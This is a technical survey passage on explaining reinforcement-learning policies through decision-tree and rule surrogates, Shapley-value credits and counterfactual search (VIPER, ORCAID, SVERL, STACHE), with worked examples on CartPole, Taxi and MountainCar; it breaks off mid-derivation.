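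A DQN agent earned the maximum score of 21 in Atari Pong, using the positions and movements of the ball and paddle as features instead of pixels. VIPER matched that score with a tree of 769 nodes, while DAgger, without VIPER's weights, needed 7,967. In a version of CartPole where the agent also had to move the cart to the right, a three-node tree with a single threshold on one feature earned a perfect return. The network's boundary is presumably more complicated, but Bastani and colleagues report returns and not fidelity, so we don't know how often the tree and the network chose the same action.

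### What the proofs cover

A tree is easier to verify than a network because each leaf covers a box of states. If the physics is also simple, a program can write the whole system as linear inequalities and search for a state that violates a safety property. If no such state exists, the property is proved for every state in the specified range, including states that no episode visited. Bastani and colleagues ran four kinds of check.

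| Check | States it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong: the paddle never misses | Ball starts anywhere in the upper half, vertical speed 1 to 2 | Counterexample found; none after a repair |
| CartPole: the pole stays up | All four features start within ±0.05; first 10 steps only | Proved, for a linear approximation of the physics |
| CartPole: the system settles at the upright position | A region that includes every state within ±0.03 | Proved, for a polynomial approximation and a different teacher |
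| Atari Pong: small changes leave the action the same | Surroundings of 5 random states | Action constant within distances of 0.5 to 2.8 |

In Toy Pong, a ball bounces around a box with a paddle at the bottom. VIPER's 31-node tree played it perfectly in the tests. To prove that the tree never loses, the researchers tried to show that a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps, since the same argument then applies from the new position. Their solver found an exception. If the ball starts close to the screen's edge, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it. Adding a node to the top of the tree fixed this, as did lengthening the paddle, and the solver found no further exceptions in either case.

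The original network did not fail in that state, so the copying introduced the fault. The researchers add that they cannot tell whether the network fails elsewhere. The proof about the repaired tree doesn't help, because it concerns the tree's actions, and the network may act differently. The proof covers the controller in use only if engineers replace the network with the tree, rather than keeping the network and using the tree to explain it.

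The CartPole results are narrower. The safety proof covers 10 steps of a 200-step episode. Neither the trained network nor its tree was stable, so for the stability proof the researchers used a tree that copied a controller computed from the equations of motion. That result therefore doesn't apply to a policy learned by reinforcement.

The robustness check comes closest to explaining a boundary. It calculates the distance from a given state to the nearest leaf with a different action, which is the state's exact distance from the tree's decision boundary. This took less than three seconds per state. For a separately trained network, the verification tool Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the five states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

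### The size of the trees

A binary tree with 769 nodes has 384 tests and 385 leaves. A reader could follow one path through it but could hardly keep the whole partition in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this objection to VIPER, arguing that one can always list the rules behind an action, but people cannot work through a deep tree themselves. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds that VIPER's trees do not make the best possible trade-off between size and performance. Harder tasks need much larger trees. For the simulated running robot HalfCheetah, Bastani and colleagues needed 9,757 nodes to earn 4,014 points, compared with the network's 4,189. A tree may be unable to represent some networks well, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a tree extracted from such a network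 performs poorly.

Ordinary trees can only cut parallel to the axes, which is part of the problem. Suppose the true boundary is the diagonal of a square, as it is for the CartPole rule $\theta + \dot{\theta} > 0$ with both features on the same scale. A tree that cuts the square into 25 vertical strips, with one threshold in each, has 50 leaves and still gives the wrong action on 1% of the area. A tree with one slanted cut needs only two leaves to give the right action everywhere.

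### ORCAID: slanted cuts and linear actions

*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) builds trees from slanted cuts. The method is for continuous actions, such as how hard to accelerate, so each leaf holds a linear formula for the action instead of a fixed choice.

In the first stage, ORCAID prepares the data. It runs the network, rescales each continuous feature to lie between 0 and 1, groups the visited states with k-means, and replaces each group with its centre. This stops the few places where agents spend much of their time from dominating the fit. ORCAID then picks centres at random, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.15 to their continuous features, and records the network's action at each resulting point. The noise extends the sample somewhat beyond the visited states. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues considered sampling the whole state space at random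 but rejected it because it scales poorly with the number of features.

Next, ORCAID grows the tree. To find a cut, it compresses the data to fewer dimensions, picks a few sampled states at random and takes the hyperplane (the higher-dimensional version of a straight line) that passes through them. It fits a linear regression to the actions on each side and scores the cut by

$$\ell = \frac{|L|}{N}\,\mathrm{MSE}_L + \frac{|R|}{N}\,\mathrm{MSE}_R,$$

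where $|L|$ and $|R|$ are the numbers of states on the left and right, $N$ is their total and MSE is the mean squared error of each regression. After trying many random hyperplanes, it keeps the best one and, if the error is still too large, adjusts it with an evolutionary search. It then divides each side in the same way until the regressions are accurate enough, too few states remain or the tree reaches its maximum depth. In each leaf it drops features that contribute little to the formula.

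The third stage merges neighbouring regions if a single formula fits both almost as well as two separate formulas did. The merged regions may come from distant branches of the tree, so the result is a list of rules whose conditions can contain "or" as well as "and".

ORCAID repeats these steps in a DAgger loop. It runs the current rules, compares their actions with the network's, and adds a state to the training data if the two actions differ by more than 1, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the network accelerates left at 0.5 and the rules accelerate right at 0.4, the difference is only 0.9, so the loop does not add that state, even though the rules push the car in the wrong direction.

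In the continuous version of MountainCar, the final model has two rules based on three linear conditions, $c_0$, $c_2$ and $c_3$:

- If $c_0$ or $c_2$ or $c_3$ holds, accelerate by $0.8x + 0.4$.
- Otherwise, accelerate by $0.6x - 0.5v - 0.9$.

Positive values accelerate the car to the right. With position $x$ and velocity $v$ rescaled to between 0 and 1, the first formula ranges from 0.4 to 1.2 and the second from −1.4 to −0.3, so the first rule always accelerates the car right and the second always left. The border between the two regions is the decision boundary. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report that these two rules perform as well as the network. They measure a model's size by counting its coefficients and conditions, which total 16 here.

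### ORCAID's results on nine tasks

The tasks ranged from MountainCar to HalfCheetah, which has 17 features and six action dimensions. The researchers compared ORCAID with ordinary trees and two other rule-learning methods, Cubist and RuleFit, using the same DAgger loop for all of them. Each result is the average of nine runs, with three surrogates for each of three trained networks.

ORCAID matched or exceeded the other methods' share of the network's return on almost every task. Cubist did slightly better on HalfCheetah, but the difference was within the margin of error, and its models were always larger than ORCAID's. Ordinary trees and RuleFit sometimes achieved less than 75% of the network's return. ORCAID's actions were also generally the closest to the network's, followed by Cubist's. A smaller average error in the actions did not always bring a higher return, because small deviations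 can add up over an episode.

The researchers also used the rules to look for weaknesses in the networks. Many of these tasks are symmetric, so a rule that works when a joint bends one way should work when it bends the other way. They mirrored some of the rules' conditions, let the mirrored rules override the network wherever they applied, and measured the return. On Swimmer, a simulated chain of links moving through fluid, the best override raised the return by 4.2%. This test is useful even if the rules copy the network imperfectly, because it runs in the real task, where a higher return shows that the network could have done better. Ordinary trees can be used the same way, and on HalfCheetah they led to improvements slightly more often than ORCAID did (19% against 14%).

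The evidence on readability is weaker because the raters were six language models rather than people. They rated the surrogates from 1 to 5 on 15 questions. For MountainCar, ORCAID averaged 4.3 and ordinary trees 2.1, but ORCAID scored slightly lower than the trees on Hopper and HalfCheetah, which are among the harder tasks, where a readable substitute would be most valuable. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave a human study and a comparison of the models' ratings with human ratings to future work.

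### Cells around example states

Another way to define regions is to choose a set of reference states and assign every other state to the nearest one, as in *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2025). Each region, called a Voronoi cell, has its own linear formula for the action.

The method starts with a single cell. The network runs for many episodes, and each state it visits helps train the formula of the cell that state falls in. At intervals, the program goes through the latest episode and compares the formulas' actions with the network's. If a cell's average error is too large and the current state is far enough from the cell's reference state, the current state becomes the reference for a new cell. The program also merges neighbouring cells whose formulas have similar coefficients. Unlike in DAgger, the network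 chooses every action, so the formulas never train on states that their own mistakes would lead to.

SimpleGoal, one of the two test tasks, is a square of side 1 with a goal in one corner and a pit in the middle, where both coordinates are between 0.4 and 0.6. The best partition has 13 cells, and its published formulas are simple enough to apply by hand. Take an agent just above the pit, at $(0.5, 0.62)$. The nearest reference state is $(0.425, 0.568)$, and its formulas are

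$$a_x = -1.267x + 0.966y - 0.056, \qquad a_y = -0.281x - 0.967y - 0.702.$$

They give about $-0.09$ and $-1.44$, and the task limits each action to between −1 and 1, so the second becomes −1. One step moves the agent by a tenth of the action, to about $(0.49, 0.52)$, which is inside the pit. A reader can thus find a fatal error with a calculator, but would have to run the network in that state to find out whether it makes the same error.

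The network probably avoids the pit more reliably than the policies distilled from it. Deproost and colleagues repeated the distillation 85 times and ran each result for 1,000 episodes. The mean return was 12.7, against 16.6 for the network, and the researchers noticed failures around the pit. In their abstract, they describe the distilled policies as matching or slightly outperforming the original. That description is more accurate for the continuous MountainCar task, where the mean return was 93.5 for both. Even there, the worst distilled run had a return of 71.1, while the network's return never fell below 93.4.

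Deproost and colleagues acknowledge that the cells are hard to read. A cell's borders depend on all the neighbouring reference states, so nobody can describe one cell without the others. Both test tasks have only two features, and they expect distance to become less meaningful with many more features. They suggest a later version should cut the state space along the axes, as ordinary trees do.

### Adding what happens next

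All these partitions show which action the agent takes in a state, but not where that action leads. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) adds this information with Abstracted Policy Graphs. The method groups recorded states by action, then splits the groups by yes-or-no features until no remaining feature makes much difference to the expected return within a group. The groups become the nodes of a graph, and arrows show how often the agent moves from one to another.

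They tested it on an invented manufacturing task in which some items require others as parts. In one example, a single node covers every state where the agent has items 2 and 3, and the action there is to make item 1. The task has 32,768 possible states. Using records from only 10% of the non-terminal ones, the method classified features as important or unimportant with over 93% accuracy. The records came from random starting points across the state space, so the test covers unseen states within the sampled range but not beyond it.

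### What each method needs

| Method | Network's action in newly generated states | New runs in the environment | Value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | Yes | Yes, with the tree in control | Q-values or action probabilities |
| ORCAID | Yes, including noisy states | Yes, with the network and then the rules in control | No |
| Voronoi cells | No | Yes, with the network in control | No |
| Abstracted Policy Graphs | No, only in recorded states | No | Yes |

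The Voronoi method could in principle work from complete recorded episodes, because the network chooses every action during training anyway. Hayes and Shah's system learns a model from demonstrations, but Topin and Veloso note that an operator has to specify the important variables and functions. VIPER's correctness and stability proofs also need equations for how the environment behaves, although its robustness check does not.

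Someone who has only logs of an agent's behaviour cannot use DAgger, because the logs do not contain the agent's actions in the new states that the surrogate reaches. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents its method as working from observed states and actions alone, but the method uses DAgger to build its decision tree, so in practice it requires an agent that can still be queried.

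### Can people use a tree to predict actions?

Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, gave 51 online participants a decision tree and a position in a maze, and asked which of five actions the agent would take. The policies were random logical rules, not trained networks. Every tree matched its policy in at least 99% of test positions drawn from the whole maze, so participants' mistakes came almost entirely from misreading the tree.

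The study compared complete trees, which give the action in every leaf, with contrastive trees, in which some leaves are instead labelled "same as Alice". Alice was a character whose simple policy participants had memorised beforehand. Small trees had four or five leaves and large ones had nine or ten.

Participants answered faster with complete trees than with contrastive trees when both were large, and when the complete tree was smaller. They also found small complete trees easier. Contrastive trees were never significantly better, even when they were much smaller than complete trees, perhaps because people also had to keep Alice's policy in mind. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 92% and did not differ significantly between the two kinds.

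These figures are not very reassuring for larger trees. The researchers excluded 36 of the 87 people who started because they failed the practice questions. The remaining participants still made mistakes on 10% to 16% of the questions with large complete trees, which had at most ten leaves, compared with 385 in VIPER's Pong tree.

One solution is to show only the path that applies to the current state. Zhang and colleagues had a language model turn such paths into ordinary prose and asked 29 participants to predict an agent's next move in a search-and-rescue game. The odds of a correct answer were about four times as high with the prose as with no explanation, and about 18 times as high as with a plain transcription of the same path, so the transcription may have been worse than no explanation. However, participants could not reliably tell when the prose contained false information.

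## The view that an explanation covers only the states the policy visits

One way to avoid false predictions outside the sampled range is to treat an explanation as a description of the policy only in the states the policy visits. Users would then have no explanation for other states, instead of an unreliable one.

### Why leave the other states out

Training shapes a network's actions only through the states in its training data. A CartPole agent never has to act with the pole leaning at 0.3 radians, so its action there is a side effect of what it learned in other states and makes no difference in ordinary use. An explanation that also covers such states will be longer, or less accurate in the states the agent visits.

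Many combinations of feature values are also impossible. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) uses the code-breaking game Mastermind as a test. In the smallest version, the agent has two guesses at a two-letter code made of As and Bs. After each guess, it learns how many letters are in the right place and how many are correct but misplaced. Eight features describe the board, and only 53 boards can occur. Freely combining the values that each feature takes on those boards gives 11,664 boards, of which about 1 in 220 can occur. On one of the impossible boards, the agent has guessed AA and learned that both letters are correct but misplaced. A network would still return a next guess for this board, but that guess would not help anyone understand how the agent plays.

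The argument is weaker for unvisited states that could still occur, such as a gust of wind pushing a CartPole agent near the end of its track. The Mastermind board is impossible because no hidden code could produce it. A method restricted to visited states leaves out both kinds of state.

### On-manifold and off-manifold credits

Beechey and colleagues, and SILVER after them, fill in missing features by averaging the policy's output over visited states that share the known ones. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, call this approach on-manifold, because correlated data tend to lie on a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all feature values. The off-manifold alternative keeps the known features and copies the missing ones from a random data point, whether or not the two parts fit together. For a policy that gives action $a$ the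 probability $\pi(a \mid s)$, the off-manifold value of a set $C$ of known features is

$$ v_{\text{off}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(a \mid s_C, S'_{\bar C})\bigr],$$

where $S'$ is a random visited state and $\bar C$ is the set of missing features.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the example of a car that follows road signs. At the first junction, the sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the car turns right. At the second, it points left and shows 2 miles, and the car turns left. Either feature identifies the junction, so an on-manifold calculation gives direction and distance a credit of 0.25 each for the right turn. An off-manifold calculation also runs the policy on a sign that points right and shows 2 miles, which does not exist on this route. The researchers argue that when a policy has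 to respond to an undefined state, the change in its output has no clear interpretation. In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues point out that the popular SHAP software offers only off-manifold approximations, so earlier studies that applied it to policies implicitly assumed independent features.

Frye and colleagues show that this assumption can produce wrong explanations. They generated data with 20 features that were all noisy copies of one hidden value, then made outliers by reversing the first five. A correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the largest credits. Off-manifold credits failed this test for about a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while on-manifold credits failed far less often. The off-manifold method mixes features from different data points, which created more outliers and distorted the comparison.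 The model was an outlier detector, but the same mixing would affect a policy with correlated features.

Off-manifold credits can also hide what a model relies on. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict people's incomes from census data, then retrained it to suppress its direct dependence on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data and had similar on-manifold credits, but the off-manifold credit for sex fell to zero after retraining. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a related attack that manipulated off-manifold credits by changing a model only in regions without data.

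In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) instead argue on causal grounds that the off-manifold average is the right way to drop a feature. It gives no credit to a feature that the model does not use, whereas an on-manifold calculation may give that feature credit for being correlated with one that the model does use. Beechey and colleagues reply that neural networks usually use every feature to some degree, so unused features are rare. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious difficulties with both approaches, because the on-manifold calculation requires a model of how the features are related and the off-manifold one runs the model being explained on unfamiliar inputs.

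*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the off-manifold calculation measures how the output would change if someone forced a feature to another value, while the on-manifold calculation measures how the expected output changes when someone learns the feature's value. A decision boundary is closer to the off-manifold calculation because it shows how far a feature must move before the action changes. On-manifold credits are therefore an awkward starting point for a boundary formula, even if they better describe what each feature reveals about the agent's choice.

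### What SVERL explains

Beechey and colleagues call their framework SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning). It separates an agent's behaviour from its outcomes (the return it earns) and from predictions of that return, and only the credits for behaviour concern decision boundaries. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by routes of equal length, so the sign's direction gets credit for the car's turn but none for the return it earns.

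For behaviour, the researchers prove that the on-manifold average predicts the policy's output with the smallest mean squared error of any rule that uses only the known features, when each state is weighted by how often the agent visits it. A feature's credit then measures how much it improves that prediction. The 2023 paper also warns against averaging action numbers when actions are discrete, and uses probabilities instead. The two are the same for CartPole's actions 0 and 1, because the mean action is the probability of pushing right.

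If the definition is applied strictly, the average is undefined for any state containing a feature value that the agent has never encountered, because no visited state shares that value. SVERL then gives no credits, but a formula fitted to its credits would still return an action.

### How credits change under a fixed policy

The averages are taken over the states the agent visits, so credits can change even if the policy does not. Suppose a CartPole agent pushes right in half of the states it visits. Its credits in any state sum to the action (1 for right, 0 for left) minus the mean action, so they total $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ wherever it pushes right. Then a steady wind, which the agent cannot sense, blows the cart to the left. The agent visits different states and pushes right in 80% of them. The total for a push to the right falls to $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$, and the total for a push to the left falls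 from $-0.5$ to $-0.8$.

The plane halfway between the two actions' Shapley vectors also moves. By the corrected formula from the discussion of SILVER, it lies where the credits sum to $0.5 - \bar{a}$, so it shifts from 0 to $-0.3$. The old plane at 0 would still separate the new totals of 0.2 and $-0.8$, though 0.2 would be closer to it than either total was before. If the mean had instead risen from 0.2 to 0.8, the old plane would lie at 0.3, and every push to the right would fall on the wrong side because its new total would be 0.2. With two actions numbered 0 and 1, the old plane no longer separates them once the mean has moved by more than 0.5.

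Credits can also change when the mean stays the same. Suppose each state has two binary features, and the policy's action always equals feature 1. At first the agent visits only the states $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, equally often. In state $(1,1)$, the expected action is 0.5 with no features known, and 1 with either or both known. Whichever feature is revealed first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each a credit of 0.25.

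Then the environment changes, and the agent meets all four combinations equally often. Knowing feature 1 still raises the expected action from 0.5 to 1, but knowing feature 2 leaves it at 0.5. Feature 1 now gets the full 0.5 and feature 2 gets 0.

| State | Action | Credits when the features are always equal | Credits when they vary independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 |
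| (0,0) | 0 | −0.25, −0.25 | −0.5, 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 | undefined | 0.5, 0 |
| (0,1) | 0 | undefined | −0.5, 0 |

The totals in the first two rows are the same in both columns, so checking them would not detect the change. Any method that clusters these vectors or looks for points between them has to recompute them all, because the old vectors no longer correspond to the same states.

A second policy that copies feature 2 would have the same credits in the first column. The two policies act identically while the features are equal and disagree in $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Frye and colleagues point out that models that agree on the data always have identical on-manifold credits, because the calculation evaluates them only there. This is an advantage when auditing decisions on familiar data, as in the census example. But a user can't tell from on-manifold credits which of the two policies they have,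 and they would need to know this before extending the state space.

Off-manifold credits do distinguish them. For the policy that copies feature 1, the credits in state $(1,1)$ are 0.5 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2 from the start, because the calculation includes the unvisited combinations. But the credits still depend on the visited states. If feature 1 equalled 1 in 80% of visits, its off-manifold credit would fall to 0.2 too.

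### Keeping credits up to date

Recomputing exact credits takes a lot of computation, because it requires averaging over states for every subset of features ($2^n$ subsets for $n$ features). Beechey and Şimşek's method, FastSVERL, trains one network to estimate the policy's average output when features are missing and another to predict the credits. In the smallest Mastermind game, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. Training also stabilized on a version with 36 features and at least $2.8 \times 10^{11}$ states, but nobody can calculate the exact credits there for comparison, and the researchers note that a low training loss does not establish accuracy.

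FastSVERL lacks the exact definition's built-in limit to visited states, because a trained network returns credits for any input. The proof that its networks can recover the correct credits covers only states the policy visits with positive probability. A final correction spreads any shortfall equally across the features so that the credits sum to the right total. In an unvisited state, the total would therefore look correct even if the individual credits were badly wrong.

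Continuous features cause a further difficulty, which Beechey and Şimşek do not resolve. In CartPole, two visited states almost never have exactly the same pole angle. If someone applied the definition literally to recorded data, the value of any single feature would identify one state and so determine the action. The first feature in each order would receive the whole total, and averaging over all orders would give each of the four features a quarter of it, whatever the policy. To get useful credits, one has to group similar values or train a model of how the features vary together, and the result depends on that choice.

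Sometimes the agent cannot collect new data, and only its training history is available. Earlier versions of the policy produced most of that history, so FastSVERL weights each recorded state by

$$\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

the probability of the recorded action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that took it. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, the state counts three times. In the smallest Mastermind game, this weighting reduced the error compared with unweighted history, but fresh data from the current policy did better still. In a small gridworld, the weights made matters worse until the researchers rescaled them within each batch.

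The ratio is only an approximation, because it compares action probabilities and not how often each policy reaches the state. Weighting also cannot add states that are missing from the history. It shifts the explanation towards the states the current policy visits, so it gives less weight to some of the unusual states that a wider explanation would need.

Beechey and Şimşek also trained the explanation networks alongside a learning DQN agent. With one or two explanation updates per policy update, the error in the credits for predicted return spiked when the agent's return rose sharply, but with 10 or 50 it stayed fairly low. An explanation can apparently stay accurate as the agent changes if it is updated often enough. The same approach should help when only the environment changes, but the agent has to visit the new states first, so predicting what it will do there requires another method.

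### Thresholds from logged data

Plain-language rules can also depend on the visited states. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that turns logs of an agent's behaviour into statements about when it takes each action, with features described by words such as "low" and "high". An expert can set the threshold between the words, or the program can use the median or another quantile of the logged values.

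Suppose the median cart position in the first logs is 0.1, and it moves to $-0.4$ after the wind starts. A cart at $-0.2$ used to count as "low" and now counts as "high". An old rule for high positions now applies to it, although the policy still acts the same way there. If the program generates new rules from the new logs, those rules may look different from the old ones even though the network has not changed.

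Terra and colleagues prefer to fit a small decision tree that predicts the action from one feature at a time, and to use the tree's thresholds. These rules matched the logged actions more often than rules based on medians did (49.0% against 33.8% in LunarLander, and 81.8% against 68.3% in MountainCar). Tree thresholds should also vary less between logs than medians do if the policy switches actions at a single value of one feature, because a tree can find that value in any logs with enough states on both sides of it. But if the switch depends on several features, the best threshold for one of them depends on which values the others took in the logs. An expert's threshold doesn't change with the logs, though it may divide the data badly.

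The highest and lowest categories have no outer limit. A pole angle of 0.3 radians is classed as "high", just as 0.03 is, so a rule learned from small angles also applies to large ones. If no rule covers a combination of categories, the program uses the action of the nearest rule. Terra and colleagues report how often this happens in the logs. The same count on new data would help detect unfamiliar combinations, but it would miss the extreme pole angle because that angle already has a category.

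### Stating the range

The main objection to restricting an explanation to visited states is that readers will ignore the restriction. SILVER's CartPole formulas, for example, do not show which cart positions they came from, so a reader could apply them to any position. The objection is plausible, but it is a guess about readers, because the user studies of surrogates described earlier did not test whether people notice that a state lies outside an explanation's range.

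The obvious reply is to publish the formula with the range of states it covers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly recommends that papers name the version of Shapley values they compute, and Beechey and colleagues stress that users must understand the assumptions behind the credits. A CartPole formula could carry the note "for carts within 0.5 units of the centre and poles within 0.05 radians of upright". Software that applies the formula could return no answer for other states.

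A list of minimum and maximum values is easy to read, but it describes a box, and correlated data may fill very little of that box. In a variation on an earlier example, the pole's angle $\theta$ runs from $-0.1$ to $0.1$ and its angular velocity $\dot\theta$ is always within 0.02 of $-2\theta$, so the angular velocity runs from $-0.22$ to $0.22$. The box has an area of $0.2 \times 0.44 = 0.088$, while the visited band has an area of $0.2 \times 0.04 = 0.008$, about 9% of the box. With two such pairs of features, the visited part would be under 1%. A pole that leans right at 0.1 and has zero angular velocity is inside the box but outside the band, and the two rules in the earlier example disagreed in that state.

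A better statement of this range adds one condition:

$$-0.1 \le \theta \le 0.1, \qquad |\dot\theta + 2\theta| \le 0.02.$$

Frye and colleagues describe correlated data as points that satisfy constraints between features. Tools such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most and least, can suggest linear constraints, and a person can check one or two of them by hand. But a reader could not interpret constraints on the 16 unnamed image features of the Atari surrogates.

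Linear conditions also cannot describe a gap in the middle of the data. In SimpleGoal, the task with a pit at the centre of a square, a good agent might pass the pit on either side. Its visited states would surround the pit, so any box or other convex shape that contained them all would also contain the pit. The range would need an exception, such as "except where both coordinates are between 0.4 and 0.6".

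For less regular shapes, one could store the visited states and accept a new state only if it lies within a set distance of one of them. This handles gaps and curved bands, but it requires choosing the distance and how to weight position relative to speed. The user also needs a program to check whether a new state is in range. For a small task like CartPole, a few printed conditions may be enough, with the stored states as a second check.

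## The view that the policy itself should be queried across the whole state space

When an explanation doesn't cover an unfamiliar state, anyone with access to the policy can run it there and see which action it chooses. Elashkin and Grumberg base their method, STACHE, on this. They argue that a surrogate can always differ from the policy, and that reporting only the policy's own actions avoids this problem. STACHE doesn't need the policy's weights or gradients, only the ability to submit a state and read off the action.

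Running the policy on single states explains little by itself. It leaves people unable to work out the next action for themselves, which is the same complaint Li and colleagues made about Shapley credits. People also often want to know what would have made the agent act differently, and they may not think of the right states to try. STACHE finds those states by searching outwards from the state in question.

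### How STACHE searches

STACHE works on states made up of separate factors, each with a finite set of values. In Taxi, a Gymnasium task on a five-by-five grid, the factors are the taxi's row, its column, the passenger's location (one of four landmarks, or inside the taxi) and the destination (one of the landmarks). That gives $5 \times 5 \times 5 \times 4 = 500$ states. The user decides how to split the state into factors and labels each one numerical or categorical. The distance between two states is then

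$$d(s,s') = \sum_{j \in \text{num}} |x_j - x'_j| + \sum_{j \in \text{cat}} \mathbf{1}\{x_j \ne x'_j\}.$$

Moving the taxi two rows and changing the destination produces a state at a distance of 3 from the original, whatever the new destination is. Two states are neighbours if they are one unit apart.

For a starting state $s_0$, STACHE returns a robustness region and a minimal counterfactual. The robustness region is the set of states connected to $s_0$ by a chain of neighbours in which the policy always chooses the same action. A minimal counterfactual is a state closest to $s_0$ among those where the policy chooses a different action.

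The program finds both by breadth-first search, which examines all states one step away, then all states two steps away, and so on. It queries the policy in each state. If the action is the original one, the state joins the region and its unexamined neighbours join the queue. If the action differs, the program records a counterfactual and does not search beyond it. The full version continues until it has mapped the whole region. A shorter version stops once it has examined every state at the first distance where it finds a counterfactual.

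### Why the search cannot miss the nearest counterfactual

The program never searches past a state where the action has changed, so such states could conceivably keep it from reaching a nearer counterfactual. Elashkin and Grumberg's proof relies on the order in which the search visits states and does not cover this possibility, but the missing step is short.

Let $t$ be a nearest state with a different action, at distance $r$ from $s_0$. Turn $s_0$ into $t$ one unit at a time, moving each numerical factor towards its target and swapping each categorical factor once. This takes exactly $r$ steps and produces a path

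$$s_0, s_1, \dots, s_r = t, \qquad d(s_0, s_k) = k.$$

Every state before $t$ is at a distance less than $r$ from $s_0$, so it must have the original action; otherwise it would be a nearer counterfactual than $t$. The search therefore continues through these states and reaches $t$ at step $r$. It cannot find a counterfactual earlier, because a state at distance $r$ or more takes at least $r$ steps to reach. The same argument applies to every other counterfactual at distance $r$, so the search finds them all.

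The proof assumes that all the intermediate states exist. They do if every combination of factor values counts as a state, including combinations that never occur in the task.

### Results in Taxi and MiniGrid

Elashkin and Grumberg applied the method to a DQN agent at three stages of training, using two starting states. In one, the taxi is at the passenger's landmark and should pick the passenger up. In the other, it should drive south towards a passenger.

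| Correct action | Untrained | Halfway | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 9 states (drives north into a wall) | 3 states (picks up) | 3 states (picks up) |
| Drive south | not reported | 1 state (drives north) | 125 states (drives south) |

The states in the trained agent's pickup region differ only in destination, which is sensible because the destination does not matter until the passenger is on board. Two of the starting state's nine neighbours are in the region, so the other seven are minimal counterfactuals. Moving the taxi down a row or the passenger to another landmark makes the agent drive instead of picking up the passenger.

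In one of the seven, the agent probably never has to act. The region includes only three of the four possible destinations, so the fourth must change the action. The fourth is presumably the landmark where the taxi and passenger already are, and the agent encounters that state only after a successful drop-off, when the episode is over.

Elashkin and Grumberg conclude that training shrinks the regions for actions that require precision and enlarges those for general navigation. The table is consistent with this, but it covers only one starting state of each kind. The untrained agent in the table drove into a wall even though its region was three times as large as the trained agent's, so size alone is a poor measure of quality.

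They also tested a PPO agent in MiniGrid, where it has to cross a small empty room to a goal. In one state the agent moves forward, and the region is a corridor of 16 states in which it keeps going. In another it also moves forward, but the region has only 2 states, and shifting the agent by one cell makes it turn. Elashkin and Grumberg call the second decision brittle. That is plausible in an empty room, where neighbouring cells seldom require different actions, but in Taxi they interpreted an equally small region as precision. To tell brittleness from precision, a person has to know what the agent should do in the neighbouring states.

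### What remains true when states are added

Suppose someone extends the state space from $S$ to a larger set $S'$. The policy acts as before in the old states, the distances between them stay the same, and old neighbours remain neighbours. Write $\mathcal{R}$ for the robustness region of $s_0$ and $r$ for the distance to its nearest counterfactual. Then

$$\mathcal{R}_S(s_0) \subseteq \mathcal{R}_{S'}(s_0), \qquad r_{S'}(s_0) \le r_S(s_0).$$

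Adding states cannot shrink the region, because every chain of neighbours that connected a state to $s_0$ is still there. The distance to the nearest counterfactual cannot increase, because the old counterfactual is still available, but it may decrease if the new states include a closer one.

A track with numbered cells can show both effects. The agent pushes left (L) or right (R), and at first only cells 0 to 4 exist.

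| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (new) | 6 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | L | L | R | R | R | R | L |

For a cart in cell 4, the original region is cells 2 to 4, and the nearest counterfactual is cell 1, three cells away. With the new cells, the region extends to cell 5, and the nearest counterfactual is cell 6, two cells away. The statement "moving the cart three cells left is the smallest change that flips the action" is now false, although all five recorded actions are still correct and moving the cart to cell 1 still flips the action. Claims about the action in a particular state remain true after the extension, but claims that no nearer state flips the action, or that the region ends at a certain cell, hold only for the range the program searched.

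To repair the explanation, one only has to query the new states less than three cells away and check whether cell 1 is still the nearest counterfactual. If a wind only changes how often the agent visits the old states, the explanation needs no repair, whereas Shapley credits can change in every state.

The answers depend on the track's step size and the agent's inputs. If someone adds half-steps to the track, cells 2 and 3 are no longer neighbours, and a push to the left at 2.5 would split the old region. If the agent gains a new input, such as wind speed, someone has to check the old answers again on its new network.

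### Exact boundaries for continuous inputs

CartPole's features are continuous, so its states can't be listed one by one, and querying a fine grid of points might miss a narrow decision region between them. Many policy networks allow an exact calculation because their hidden units use the ReLU function, $\max(0, z)$, which is a straight line on either side of zero. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the whole network is an affine function (linear plus a constant). A network with finitely many units has finitely many such patterns, which divide the input space into finitely many linear regions.

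Within linear region $q$, the score of action $a$ is $f_a(s) = w_{a,q} \cdot s + b_{a,q}$. Actions $i$ and $j$ tie where

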